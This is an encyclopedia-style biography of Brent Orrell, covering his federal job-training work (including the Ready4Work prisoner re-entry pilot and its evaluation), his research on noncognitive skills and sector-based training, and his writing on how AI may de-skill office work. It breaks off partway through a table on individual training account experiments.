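# Brent Orrell's career, from federal job training to AI and work

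## Congress and the Bush administration, to 2009

Brent Orrell is an American policy researcher and former federal official who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, and in 2026 he became co-director of a bipartisan commission on AI and American workers. His career is relevant to the debate about AI and jobs because in 2008 he was acting head of the federal agency that pays for retraining people who lose their jobs.

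### How federal job training works

That agency is the Employment and Training Administration (ETA), the part of the US Department of Labor that funds and oversees job training, job placement and unemployment insurance. The ETA sends money by formula to the states and trains almost nobody itself. The states pass most of the money to local boards, which oversee job centers where people can search for openings, get help with a résumé or ask about courses. This network is called the public workforce system. Congress set up its modern structure in the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 and revised it in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014.

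In Orrell's years at the department, any adult could walk into a job center and use its basic services. Publicly funded training was harder to get. Under the 1998 law, adults and laid-off workers qualified only if they had tried the center's job-search help and counseling and still hadn't found a job that would support them. People on low incomes had priority when money ran short. (The 2014 law dropped the requirement to try other services first.) Those who qualified could receive an individual training account, a voucher commonly worth a few thousand dollars, for a course they chose from the state's approved list. Orrell later proposed expanding these accounts.

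The law's three main grants, for adults, laid-off workers and young people, were small for a country the size of the United States. They came to about $3 billion a year in the late 2000s, or roughly $20 for each person in the labor force. The Bush administration proposed a second kind of voucher. In a budget summary, *Job Training*, it asked for $50 million for "Personal Reemployment Accounts" of up to $3,000 each, for the unemployed workers who most needed help.

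### Congressional staff, 1987 to 2001

Orrell is from Oregon and earned a degree in European history at the University of Oregon in 1986. He then spent 14 years on House and Senate staffs, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Biography of Deputy Assistant Secretary* (2008). *Brent R. Orrell Biography* (2008), which a blogger reposted and which appears to come from a government website, gives the fullest list of the members he worked for. It says he handled health care, welfare and judiciary issues for Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, from 1989 to 1996. It says he then worked for three Republicans: Senator Dan Coats of Indiana until 1998, Representative Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota until 2000, and then Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas, for whom he became legislative director. Of these jobs, the White House's announcement of Orrell's later nomination lists only the one with Brownback,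 so the others are probable rather than certain.

Orrell's two years with Coats seem the most important for what came next. He was the lead staff member on the Project for American Renewal, a package of bills to support the social work of religious and community organizations, and he oversaw a narrower package for poor urban areas. When George W. Bush became president in 2001 and promised to open federal social-service grants to more churches and neighborhood groups, Orrell had already worked on the idea in Congress.

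### The faith-based center and Ready4Work

Bush set up a White House Office of Faith-Based and Community Initiatives in his first weeks in office, along with matching centers in several departments. Orrell was the first director of the Labor Department's center, from 2001 to 2005. He designed a program of small grants for religious and community groups that helped poor people find work. He also ran a project that encouraged state and local workforce officials to partner with these groups.

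His largest project there was Ready4Work, a three-year trial program for people coming out of prison. The Labor Department credits Orrell as the program's author, but others had a large share in it. Bauldry and McClanahan (2008) write in the final evaluation, *Ready4Work*, that Public/Private Ventures, a nonprofit that tested social programs, developed the trial with money from the ETA, the Annie E. Casey Foundation and the Ford Foundation. Public/Private Ventures also managed the sites and published the evaluation.

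Ready4Work was based on research showing that former prisoners who find steady work and form social ties commit fewer new crimes. It therefore combined help with finding a job, a case manager who could refer people to drug treatment or housing, and a mentor. Hardly any program for adult ex-prisoners had tried mentoring before. Participants had to be between 18 and 34, have most recently been imprisoned for a nonviolent felony, and be no more than 90 days out of prison. Sites could enroll up to 40 percent of their participants shortly before release.

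Participants could use the program for up to a year. They usually spent the first week or two learning how to write a résumé and how to behave at work. The evaluators called these "soft skills," which are close to the noncognitive skills Orrell later wrote about at AEI. Some participants went on to training for a particular industry, but most started looking for work straight away, with help from a job placement specialist. The program also offered mentoring, either one to one or in groups that typically met every week or two.

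Ten cities started in 2003 and an eleventh joined in 2004. Religious organizations led seven of the sites: Houston, Jacksonville, Los Angeles, Milwaukee, New York, Oakland and Washington. Secular nonprofits led the Chicago and Philadelphia sites, the city government ran the Memphis site, and in Detroit a for-profit company, America Works, worked with a local church.

Between October 2003 and August 2006, 4,482 people enrolled. Their average age was 26, about three quarters were African American, and 80 percent were men. Half had been arrested at least five times, and 39 percent had no high school diploma or equivalent. More than half of those who answered said crime had provided at least half of their income in the year before prison.

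Official figures for Ready4Work's cost differ. The reposted biography lists $32.5 million, while the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put the cost at $19.5 million, perhaps because the two count different funders. Dividing these totals by enrollment gives about $4,400 to $7,300 a person, but both estimates are rough because Ready4Work also had a juvenile branch at six sites.

### What the results could and could not establish

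Ready4Work mostly succeeded in getting local groups to deliver services. Almost all participants met a case manager, and 80 percent received employment services, for an average of 29 hours. Mentoring was harder to provide. The sites recruited 1,013 mentors, nearly a third of them former prisoners, but only 55 percent of participants ever met one.

Bauldry and McClanahan found that 56 percent of participants worked for at least a month while in the program. Of those who stayed in the program long enough, 33 percent held a job for three consecutive months and 15 percent for six. The average wage was $8.14 an hour, about 41 percent above the minimum wage where participants lived, and three quarters of the jobs were full-time. Manufacturing and hospitality provided the most jobs.

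For re-offending, the evaluators set police and court records beside a Bureau of Justice Statistics study of prisoners released across the country in 1994.

| Share of former prisoners with | Ready4Work, 1 year | National study, 1 year | Ready4Work, 3 years | National study, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new arrest | 38.3% | 44.1% | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| A new conviction | 21.4% | 21.5% | 39.0% | 46.9% |
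| A new state prison sentence | 8.7% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 25.4% |

The three-year figures favor the program, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The national study counted arrests in every state, whereas the Ready4Work evaluators had only local or in-state records. About 7.6 percent of the national group had an arrest outside the state that released them, so this difference in records could account for a large part of the 10.5-point gap in arrests. The evaluators also had complete records for only about 80 percent of participants, and the comparison excludes the Washington site. However, Ready4Work took younger people in big cities, who may have been more likely to re-offend than the average ex-prisoner, and that would make its figures look worse than they should.

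The study's main weakness, which no adjustment of this kind can fix, is that it had no comparison group. Participants volunteered for Ready4Work, and people who sign up for a year of job help and mentoring within weeks of leaving prison may well be more determined to stay out of crime than those who don't. They might have done better than others even without the program. The mentoring results have the same flaw. Participants who met with a mentor were almost twice as likely to find a job, but motivated people are more likely both to meet with a mentor and to get hired. A randomized trial addresses this problem by randomly assigning eligible applicants to the program or a control group, so that the two groups are equally motivated on average.

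Bauldry and McClanahan acknowledged that they could not credit good outcomes to the program, and wrote that their research set out to learn whether community and religious groups could run such a program at all. They still called the model "extremely promising" in their conclusion, which is a generous reading of evidence gathered by the organization that had built it. In April 2006 the Labor Department hired an outside firm, Social Policy Research Associates, to check the quality of the program's data, but this could not make up for the lack of a control group.

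### From pilot to presidential initiative

Bush proposed a four-year, $300 million Prisoner Re-entry Initiative in his State of the Union address of January 2004, three months after Ready4Work enrolled its first participants and before the program had been evaluated. The plan drew on Ready4Work's mix of job help and mentoring and added transitional housing. The Labor, Justice, and Housing and Urban Development departments were to share the work.

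As evidence, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) gave early counts from two Ready4Work sites. Exodus Transitional Community in East Harlem had served 290 people in 2003, three of whom returned to prison. The Memphis program had served more than 1,500 over three years, four of whom returned. The fact sheet does not give a follow-up period for either count or explain how staff tracked people who lost touch with the program. These numbers are hard to believe as measures of success, given the later finding that a third of Ready4Work participants were back in prison or jail on a new sentence within three years.

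The initiative still went ahead, and the Labor Department made its first 30 awards in November 2005. In April 2008 Bush signed the Second Chance Act, which wrote key parts of the initiative into law. In January 2009 the U.S. Department of Labor (2009) awarded nearly $5.5 million to 18 more groups. Orrell said in the release that steady work, mentoring and moral support "help break the cycle of despair." The department reported that more than 17,000 people had enrolled, with more than 11,000 job placements. It put the re-offending rate among participants at 15 percent, compared with a national average of 44 percent.

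A randomized trial eventually tested that kind of claim. Wiegand and Sussell (2016), in *Evaluation of the Re-Integration of Ex-Offenders (RExO) Program*, studied 24 of the original grantees of the initiative, which the Obama administration had renamed RExO. During 2010 the researchers assigned 2,804 applicants to the program and 1,851 to a control group, then followed both for three years. Government records of employment, arrests and imprisonment showed no effect on jobs or re-offending. In a survey, participants reported fewer new arrests than the control group, but when the researchers checked the answers against official records, the difference appeared to come from biased reporting.

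Both groups in the trial, including the people who had no access to the program, re-offended noticeably less than the national average. The applicants were already less likely to re-offend than the average released prisoner before anyone helped them, a possibility that the Ready4Work study could not rule out. The Labor Department's 2009 comparison of participants with all released prisoners was therefore bound to make the program look better than it was.

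The trial still does not show whether Ready4Work itself worked. Participation averaged about twelve weeks, against eight months in the pilot, and members of the control group could get similar help elsewhere in their cities. Wiegand and Sussell also point out that a program that fails to raise employment cannot show whether employment reduces crime. They describe an earlier trial of the Center for Employment Opportunities, a New York program that gave former prisoners temporary jobs, in which the gain in employment faded within a year but re-offending fell. It is fair to conclude that job-readiness classes, mentoring and referrals, in the amounts the federal grants paid for, did not change much.

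### The dispute over religious groups

Critics of the faith-based initiative objected mainly on constitutional grounds. The First Amendment bars the government from establishing religion, and they argued that grants to churches would make taxpayers pay for worship and preaching aimed at people who had few other places to get help. Many also objected to giving public money to employers that hire only members of their own faith.

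InnerChange Freedom Initiative, which led Ready4Work's Houston site with a Baptist church, also ran a Bible-based program inside an Iowa prison. In December 2007, a federal appeals court held that Iowa's payments for that program were unconstitutional. The ruling did not concern Ready4Work, but some Ready4Work mentors took participants to church as one of their shared activities, so the service and the religion could be hard to separate.

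The administration's legal answer was an executive order that Bush signed in December 2002. It let religious groups keep their religious character, but they had to hold worship and religious teaching apart from federally funded services and could not turn anyone away over belief. The practical answer came from Mason Bishop (2006), who told the Senate Judiciary Committee on the Labor Department's behalf that religious and community groups "often possess unique strengths and resources." HHS described them as trusted institutions in the neighborhoods to which most prisoners return.

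Ready4Work lends the practical argument some support. More than half of its mentors heard about the program through a congregation, and the sites recruited large numbers of African American men, whom mentoring programs usually struggle to attract. Participants were no more religious than prisoners in a Mississippi study that the evaluators used for comparison, so the churches do not seem to have drawn only believers. The main results pool all 11 sites, so they do not show whether the churches did the job better than secular groups.

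### Welfare, refugees and the top job at the ETA

Orrell left the Labor Department in June 2005 to become deputy assistant secretary for policy and external relations at the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of HHS that runs cash welfare, Head Start, child support and refugee programs. During 2007 he was also deputy director of the White House faith-based office. In October 2007 he became acting director of ACF's Office of Refugee Resettlement while keeping the policy post. ACF's *ACF Organization Chart* lists him in both positions. These jobs broadened his work from job training to other programs for poor families.

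Orrell returned to the Labor Department in early 2008, but published accounts differ on his position there. The EvoLLLution's *Brent Orrell*, an author profile on an education website, mentions only that Bush nominated him as assistant secretary for the Employment and Training Administration, the agency's top post. The Org's *Brent Orrell*, a career listing, gives his title as acting assistant secretary. The Labor Department's biography, last updated on January 13, 2009, gives it as "Deputy Assistant Secretary."

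On March 14, 2008, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, whose members deal with the Employment and Training Administration (ETA) over permits for foreign workers, relayed a Labor Department notice under the heading *Brent Orrell to Serve as ETA Acting Assistant Secretary* (2008). Orrell had become the agency's principal deputy assistant secretary and would lead it while the top post was vacant. On June 19, the White House announced that Bush would nominate him to fill the post permanently, succeeding Emily Stover DeRocco, and the nomination went to the Senate.

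The Senate never confirmed him. According to the Congressional Research Service, it returned his nomination to the president on January 2, 2009, under the rule for nominations that senators have neither confirmed nor rejected by the end of a session. The Senate returned 34 of Bush's 172 nominations to full-time department posts in that Congress the same way, three of them at the Labor Department. The service also lists Orrell as acting assistant secretary in December 2008. Federal law normally limits acting service to 210 days but suspends the limit while a nomination is pending, which would explain how he could still hold the role nine months after taking it on. He therefore led the ETA as acting assistant secretary for most of 2008, as the country slid into recession.

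## Consulting and the first years at AEI, 2009 to 2022

Orrell went into consulting in January 2009, the month the Bush administration ended. He became a vice president at ICF International, a firm that does contract work for federal agencies, and oversaw projects in job training and social services. He was also senior vice president for federal human services at The Lewin Group, a similar firm, where his team won more than $4 million in projects within nine months. The Org lists him at ICF from January 2009 to May 2021 and at AEI from February 2018, which would mean the two overlapped by more than three years.

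Orrell was a visiting fellow at AEI in 2018, a resident fellow by January 2020 and a senior fellow by July 2022, when he discussed the modern workplace in *Worked Up* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Remnant. His first subjects at AEI were job training, criminal justice reform and poverty, which he knew from his years in government. He edited *Rethinking Reentry*, on people leaving prison, and by October 2020 he was hosting his own podcast, *Hardly Working with Brent Orrell*. LanguaTalk's list for the podcast includes episodes from that month on automation and on liberal arts courses in prison, and a series on prisoner re-entry from March 2022.

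In a November 2023 interview on The Great Antidote, a podcast about economics and policy, he explained how he had come to these subjects. He had wanted a career in foreign policy, but in Washington he was competing for junior jobs with people who had doctorates. He turned instead to an old interest in the history of cities, which led him to ask why people are poor and whether government programs help them.

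### The argument of "STEM Without Fruit"

Orrell's first report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), *STEM Without Fruit: How Noncognitive Skills Improve Workforce Outcomes*, came out in November 2018. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, fields that employers and educators had urged students to study for decades. Noncognitive skills are personal and social abilities, such as self-control, communication and teamwork, rather than technical or academic knowledge. Orrell later wrote in AEI's *Degrees of Risk* (2025) that the country had gone too far in promoting STEM when employers were clearly asking for noncognitive skills.

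According to THE Journal's *'All-hands-On' STEM Approach May be Overkill* (2018), Orrell put STEM workers at only 6.2 percent of the workforce in 2015. Federal forecasters expected STEM jobs to grow faster than others, but from this small base and at a slowing rate. Even a very successful STEM campaign would leave most Americans in other kinds of work.

Many of those who do enter the field leave it. Orrell took this point from a study by David Deming, a Harvard economist, and Kadeem Noray, then a doctoral student there. He had described the study two months earlier in an opinion article, *Are we creating a STEM dead end?* (2018). Deming and Noray found that STEM graduates start out earning much more than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks by more than half in their first ten years of work. Pay flattens most in specialties where technology changes fastest. The pattern holds for applied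 subjects such as engineering and computer science, but not for pure sciences such as physics and biology. After ten years, 58 percent of people with STEM degrees had left the field.

Deming and Noray's explanation is that an applied degree teaches the newest techniques, which employers pay well for until newer ones replace them. Orrell suggested another cause, that people learn more slowly as they age. In Deming and Noray's account, though, an engineer's skills lose value even if the engineer learns as quickly as ever. The figures don't show that STEM is a bad choice, since half of the advantage remained and some of those who left had moved into better-paid management, although Orrell noted that most had not. He drew a more careful lesson from an updated version of the study in *Running Hard, But Not Keeping Up* (2020): technical skills will get someone a good job, but a long career also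 takes skill with people.

One of Orrell's main findings in the report was that employers value noncognitive skills above job-specific ones, according to the John Locke Foundation's *AEI report laments STEM without fruit* (2018). He thought the shortage was worst in middle-skill occupations, which usually require some training after high school but not a four-year degree. In a passage quoted by Econ Americas, he wrote that employers complain "in survey after survey" about workers who lack qualities such as perseverance, integrity and dependability.

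Surveys like these are weak evidence on their own. Employers lose nothing by complaining, and one who can't find dependable workers may be paying too little. Orrell's case is stronger when it rests on what employers pay for, which is better evidence. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, reported in October 2016 that jobs demanded more noncognitive skills than in the past, that the labor market increasingly rewarded them, and that people with fewer of them were falling behind. In NBER's *The Value of Soft Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming described research showing that cognitive skills raised pay much less in the early and mid-2000s than around 1990.

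### Why Orrell starts with the family

Orrell traced the shortage of noncognitive skills to early childhood. He argued that children learn self-control and cooperation mostly by watching and dealing with the people around them, and only later and less easily from formal lessons. A chaotic or frightening home interferes with this, and what he called "adverse childhood events" can leave a child less able to pay attention and manage emotions. Because people learn most of what they know from other people, a child who can't concentrate or get along with a teacher will also learn less reading and math.

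This is why he thinks prevention works better than repair. Each skill makes the next one easier to learn, so help at age three has more time to produce benefits than help at age thirty. Parents also pass on what they know. In the 2023 interview, Orrell said that once a family has lost these habits, it is very hard for outsiders to restore them in the next generation.

He therefore wanted government to help families form, prevent divorce and improve early childhood education, especially in low-income communities. For adults, he recommended courses that teach technical and noncognitive skills together. He has since pointed to nurse home visiting, a federally funded program in which registered nurses teach new mothers, most of them unmarried, how to care for their children. Researchers have followed families in such programs for more than 30 years and, by Orrell's account, found lasting benefits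 for the children.

The link to family structure is the weakest part of the argument. Orrell blamed a decline in American workers' literacy, numeracy and skills on the breakdown of the family, as divorces and births outside marriage rose. But poverty and unemployment also strain marriages and harm children, so some children of divorced parents would have struggled even if their parents had stayed together. In 2023 he took a position that is easier to defend, saying that children do far better with the support of two loving parents, "even if they're not together."

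### Whether programs can raise these skills

Orrell's proposals depend on knowing how to improve noncognitive skills, and there is serious doubt that anyone does. Deming, whose work Orrell relied on, has written that economists poorly understand what soft skills are, how to measure them and whether people can develop them. A test can measure algebra fairly well, but researchers usually have to measure perseverance by asking people about themselves or asking their teachers, who may have different standards.

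The label also covers traits that can have opposite effects. *The Economic Value of Childhood Socio-Emotional Skills* (Del Bono, Etheridge and Garcia, 2026) compared teachers' assessments of British children born in 1970 with how those children later fared at work. Children with attention problems did worse as adults, partly because they got less education, which supports Orrell's concern about attention. But children with conduct problems later earned more, worked more and liked their jobs better, so a program that improved children's behavior would not necessarily raise their later earnings.

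The evidence on preschool is mixed. A large randomized trial of Head Start, the federal preschool program run by Orrell's old agency, ACF, compared four-year-olds who won a lottery for places at oversubscribed centers with those who lost. Brookings reports that the winners knew more letters at the end of the year, but that by third grade the two groups no longer differed in cognitive, social or emotional abilities. But the economist James Heckman and his co-authors conclude that high-quality early programs improve character in lasting ways, and that many help people later in life without raising their cognitive test scores. Both findings can be true if quality matters a great deal. Prevention would then depend on whether the government could run excellent programs for millions of children, and Head Start's record is discouraging.

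Evidence on adults is thinner. *Teaching soft skills in workforce programs* examined WorkAdvance, which trained low-income adults in both technical and soft skills. Participants and employers considered the soft skills just as important as the technical ones, but even after the training, many participants who lost their jobs lost them because of problems with soft skills. The study also notes that little rigorous evidence exists on how to teach these skills. Ready4Work had offered similar lessons 15 years before Orrell's report, and the later trial of its successor program found no effect on employment.

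In May 2021 Orrell published *Minding our workforce*, a volume of essays by researchers and practitioners on how noncognitive skills develop in the brain, what they are worth in the labor market, and how job training and social services might teach them. One contributor, Georgetown University labor economist Harry Holzer, soon joined him on a larger project.

### The Workforce Futures Initiative

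That project was the Workforce Futures Initiative, a research collaboration of AEI, the Brookings Institution and Harvard Kennedy School on the future of work and the public workforce system. It began in August 2021. According to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library, its purpose is to produce short, practical reviews of existing research for federal, state and local policymakers. The initiative also brings researchers together with people who run training programs to discuss policy and decide what needs further study. Its subjects include the 2014 workforce law, community colleges and the quality of job market information.

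A conference biography says Orrell has led the initiative since 2021, while a New America profile credits him with leading AEI's part in it. The profile seems more accurate, because the American Enterprise Institute's *Workforce Futures Initiative* (2023) lists him on the steering committee with Holzer, Greg Wright of Brookings and Rachel Lipson of Harvard.

The group first planned to write playbooks to help state and local agencies quickly adopt proven methods, but it found few proven methods to include. Orrell explained why in Futuro Health's *Brent Orrell, Senior Fellow at The American Enterprise Institute*, a podcast interview recorded nearly two years into the work. Randomized trials are expensive, and they require organizations to turn away people who need help so that researchers have a control group, which few organizations want to do. Orrell added that a program that hasn't been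 tested in a trial may still work.

The main exception was sector-based training, which he called "one of the rare gems" in the field. A training organization talks to many employers in one local industry, such as hospitals, and teaches the skills they all need. The best programs teach both technical and soft skills and give trainees a lot of personal support. Several randomized trials have found that such programs raise earnings. Orrell said they can move people from jobs paying $16,000 a year to jobs paying $60,000, though this is what a successful graduate can achieve, not the average gain.

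He thinks the soft skills set these programs apart. He may be right, but the trials compared people who received the whole package with people who received none of it, so they can't show how much of the gain came from learning to work with others rather than from learning a trade or being introduced to employers who were hiring.

Expanding the programs is difficult because the personal attention that seems to make them work is expensive. Orrell wanted to expand them from a few thousand trainees a year to tens of thousands. He proposed that Congress spend significantly more on sector-based training, but first write standards into law so that only programs close to the tested model could get the money. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had set such standards for nurse home visiting. He thought this was a safer use of public money than making community college free for everyone.

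### Agency and who should direct training

In a 2022 essay on "agency," by which he means people's ability to shape their own circumstances, Orrell argued that workers rather than government agencies should direct their own training. He said on The Great Antidote that everyone faces constraints, but people still have substantial control over their lives and need to believe that they do. In his view, they shouldn't leave improving their skills to a school, an employer or the government. He connected this to his earlier work by arguing that noncognitive skills allow a person to notice an opportunity and act on it.

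As part of his argument, Orrell said he had arrived in Washington as a committed liberal and moved toward libertarianism after working in government and seeing how little it often achieved, especially for the disadvantaged people who depend on it most. He still sees a role for government, including paying for some of the training. In Fed Communities' *Millions ready to work but face barriers, new and old*, he called for better individual training accounts (vouchers that the public workforce system already offers) and for lifelong learning accounts modeled on retirement savings plans.

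The case for letting workers choose is that they know their own interests and circumstances, and officials are not good at predicting which skills employers will want in ten years. But choosing a course well takes planning, persistence and good information. If Orrell is right that hard childhoods leave many low-income workers less able to plan and persist, the people who most need training would be the least able to use a voucher well. Good advice would help, but it is scarce. Orrell cited the president of Northern Virginia Community College, who had told the initiative that her college had about one guidance counselor for every thousand students.

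The initiative's best evidence, which is for sector-based training, is also in some tension with agency. Workers decide whether to apply, but the training organization and local employers decide what they will learn. Orrell could reconcile the two by letting workers spend their vouchers only on programs that meet a strict standard of evidence. Officials would then have to decide which programs qualify, and based on the initiative's own findings, few would.

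## From an optimistic forecast to a warning about office jobs, 2023 to 2025

In early 2023 Orrell was a member of a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. On March 31, just after the commission published its report, Orrell (2023) wrote in an article on the Chamber's website that predictions of the "end of work" had always been exaggerated, and that new technology had led to new kinds of work and higher incomes every time, though not for every worker. He cited a University of Pennsylvania study's forecast that AI would change at least a tenth of the tasks in 80 percent of American jobs, and at least half of the tasks in almost 20 percent.

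Orrell relayed the commission's main recommendations, which were retraining, better preparation of students, and tax rules that would reward companies for using AI to help workers instead of replacing them. His 2024 and 2025 reports leave out the tax idea and concentrate on helping workers adapt to whatever companies decide.

### A decade of conflicting forecasts

In February 2024, Orrell and David Veldran, a research assistant at AEI, published *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity*, a review of more than ten years of research on AI and jobs. The forecasts they collected varied widely. In 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation within two decades. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and two co-authors estimated that machines could take over about 9 percent of jobs in developed countries. Much of the gap comes from differences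 in method. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz's group looked at the tasks individual workers do, and most jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate.

Early researchers mostly expected low-paid and routine work to disappear first, but after generative AI arrived, the consulting firm McKinsey expected jobs requiring more education to be affected more. Meanwhile, studies of actual employment had found hardly any losses. *What a New Report on 10 years of AI Research Reveals* (2024), a Deseret News op-ed on the review, reported that the effects so far "ranged from nonexistent to slight and even to positive."

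Since nobody could say which skills would last, Orrell and Veldran recommended developing a range of them. They borrowed the economist Nouriel Roubini's comparison of skills to investments, where a balanced "portfolio" protects against the collapse of any one stock. They advised an engineer to work on communication, and someone good with people to learn more math and technology.

They still put noncognitive skills first, as Orrell had in "STEM Without Fruit." But AI was getting better at social tasks too. They responded that employers still prized these skills, that people need them to learn anything else, and that these skills improve life outside work. The point about learning is the most convincing because it holds even if machines become good at conversation.

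### From "bright" to "de-skilling"

A year later, Orrell was openly optimistic. In a February 11, 2025 op-ed, *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright*, he relied on a paper by David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers to argue that big technological changes take decades and create more jobs than they destroy. He wrote that the available data pointed to "positive trends for both high-skill and middle-skill workers." He gave computer coders as one example, because AI helped them work faster.

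Four months later, *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025) used coders as its first example of workers losing out and identified middle-skill office workers as the group in most danger. New evidence explains little of the change, since the report's main evidence on coders was a job index published in June 2024, eight months before the op-ed. Orrell was still hopeful about the long run, but he had mostly shifted his attention to the years of disruption before it. That summer he told a Cleveland Fed conference that he was "one of the most optimistic people I know about AI," as Fed Communities reported. He also told the audience that nobody was going to rescue them and they had to learn the technology themselves.

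### The factory parallel

The June 2025 report starts from skill-biased technological change, the theory that new technology raises demand for skilled workers and lowers it for less skilled ones. In the 1980s and 1990s, robots and computers took over routine factory tasks that had required trained workers, a change Orrell calls de-skilling, and factory employment fell sharply. Computers also made office workers more productive, so employers paid more for college graduates and more people went to college. Some factory workers moved up to supervising and maintaining the machines, but many others had to change industries, often for lower pay.

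Orrell expects the same to happen in offices. AI can already build web pages and customer interfaces, which leaves programmers with the harder work of joining systems together and checking them. He thinks demand for some of that work will probably fall too. People who combine technical knowledge with judgment and social skills should do well, while those who mainly process information will have to retrain, change industries or accept worse jobs.

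The theory doesn't fit this prediction very well. If technology simply favored skill, the least skilled workers would lose most, but Orrell expects middle-skilled workers to. "Routinization," which he and Veldran had described in 2024, fits better. Under this theory, machines replace routine tasks, many of them in middle-skill jobs, and leave people with both complex mental work and hands-on physical work. Orrell acknowledges in a note that AI could reverse the older pattern by replacing technical skills and raising demand for skilled trades and work with people.

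He applies the argument to four sectors, which by his table produce 53.3 percent of US economic output and employ 76.3 million people.

| Sector | Share of output | Workers (millions) | Work Orrell expects to shrink | Work he expects to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 21.2% | 9.2 | Basic data analysis, manual credit checks, routine financial advice | Risk management with AI, supervision of AI systems |
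| Professional and business services | 13.2% | 22.8 | Support jobs in law and consulting | Advising companies on AI, recruiting with AI |
| Government | 11.3% | 22.8 | Clerical work | Cybersecurity, explaining AI policy to the public |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | 21.5 | Scheduling, medical records, billing | Diagnosis and treatment with AI |

The 76.3 million figure includes everyone who works in these sectors, even surgeons, police officers and janitors, and Orrell doesn't estimate how many of their jobs are in danger. He does cite a Brookings study which found that generative AI could disrupt at least half of the tasks of 30 percent of US workers, but workers whose tasks change don't necessarily lose their jobs.

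A graph in the report shows the workforce as a bell curve, with most people in the middle of the skill range. After AI, the middle is lower and both ends are slightly higher, because some workers have moved up and others down. Orrell cites research by McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and others as the basis for this illustration, but he doesn't calculate the new curve from their data or estimate how many people would move each way. The direction matters because a middle that shrinks as people move up would be good news. Orrell writes that much of the earlier "hollowing out" of the middle class happened that way.

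Orrell has data to support the value of social skills, again from Deming. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required both math and social skills grew as a share of employment, while jobs that required a lot of math but few social skills shrank. These figures end a decade before ChatGPT. Orrell also describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams using AI produced better work, and he takes it as a sign that teamwork will matter more. But he adds in a note that individuals with AI outperformed teams without it, which could equally lead companies to use fewer teams.

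### Did AI reduce the number of software developers?

The report's only direct evidence that de-skilling had begun is the job index from ADP Research's *The rise—and fall—of the software developer* (2024). The paper followed more than 75,000 developers at 6,500 companies from January 2018 to January 2024 and found fewer developers at the end than at the start.

AI can't explain most of this decline. The index peaked in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Two of its three sharpest monthly drops, 4.6 and 3.5 percentage points, came in January and May 2022. The third, 3.4 points, came in January 2023, when ChatGPT was only weeks old and few companies could have reorganized around it. ADP Research pointed to a wave of hiring during the pandemic and the layoffs that followed, and suggested AI only as a possible cause. Orrell may still have been right about where coding was heading,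 but this index couldn't confirm it.

### A claims processor under the present and proposed systems

Orrell names insurance claims processors among the workers at risk. Suppose a 52-year-old processor has worked for one insurer for 15 years, earns $50,000, and loses her job because software now handles routine claims.

She can draw unemployment insurance, usually for up to 26 weeks, and get help with her job search at a job center. She may also qualify for an individual training account worth a few thousand dollars. The account pays for a course but not her rent, so when her benefits run out she must live on savings or take any job she can find. The Hamilton Project estimates that workers who lose a long-held job typically earn 15 to 25 percent less each year for the rest of their careers. For her that would be $7,500 to $12,500 a year, and the loss could be much larger if she had to change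 occupation.

A more generous program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. Orrell wants Congress to revive it as Automation Adjustment Assistance, an idea he and Veldran had raised in 2024. He doesn't set benefit levels, but the old program's rules suggest what they might be. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) describes the benefits after changes in 2011.

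If similar rules applied, the Labor Department would first certify that automation had caused the layoffs. The processor could then get tuition for a course lasting two years or more. While she trained full time, she could receive weekly payments equal to her unemployment benefit for up to 117 weeks, including any weeks on ordinary unemployment insurance. If she took a job at $40,000 instead, wage insurance for workers over 50 could cover half of the $10,000 difference for two years, for a total of $10,000, the old program's maximum.

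Certification is the hard part because an insurer may cut jobs in response to AI, a merger and falling profits all at once. Orrell doesn't explain how officials would decide whether such layoffs qualify. The Century Foundation, which has made a similar proposal, would have the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and check it against information about each layoff. The foundation's proposal would also cover job losses from trade and major changes in government policy.

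Orrell's other proposals would reach her at different times:

- **Better local data.** Official statistics are mostly national and describe the past, which he compares to driving by the rearview mirror. AEI was working with New York University, Stanford and the University of Michigan on "headlight" data that would forecast demand for skills in each region. FedScoop's *AI Will Have a Major Impact on Labor Markets* (2025) describes a plan for a nonprofit institute to combine government, school and business records. The processor might then learn which local jobs were growing before she lost hers.
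- **Larger training accounts.** She would have more to spend on a course, along with advice from a case manager or an AI coach. Later, the accounts might become savings plans that workers, employers and government all pay into.
- **AI literacy.** Schools and employers would teach people to use AI in every subject and workplace. With that training she might have moved into supervising the claims software.
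- **Early-childhood programs.** Orrell wants more spending on nurse home visits, mentoring and preschool to build noncognitive skills. These can't help her, and a child who starts preschool in 2025 won't begin a career until the 2040s.

### What the evaluations found

Orrell writes that evaluations of training accounts suggest a "self-directed approach" may be the best way to help laid-off workers. The main test was an experiment by the Employment and Training Administration (ETA), the agency he led in 2008. It randomly assigned 7,920 people at eight sites to one of three versions of the accounts and followed them for six to eight years (Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano, 2011, *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts*). The average amounts below come from the U.S. Department of Labor and Mathematica, the firm that ran the study.

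| Version | Counseling after approval for training | Average limit | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Choice, close to usual practice | Required | $3,500 | $2,861 |
| Structured Choice | Required, most intensive | $7,625 | $4,625 |
| Maximum Choice | Optional | $3,500 | $2,888 |

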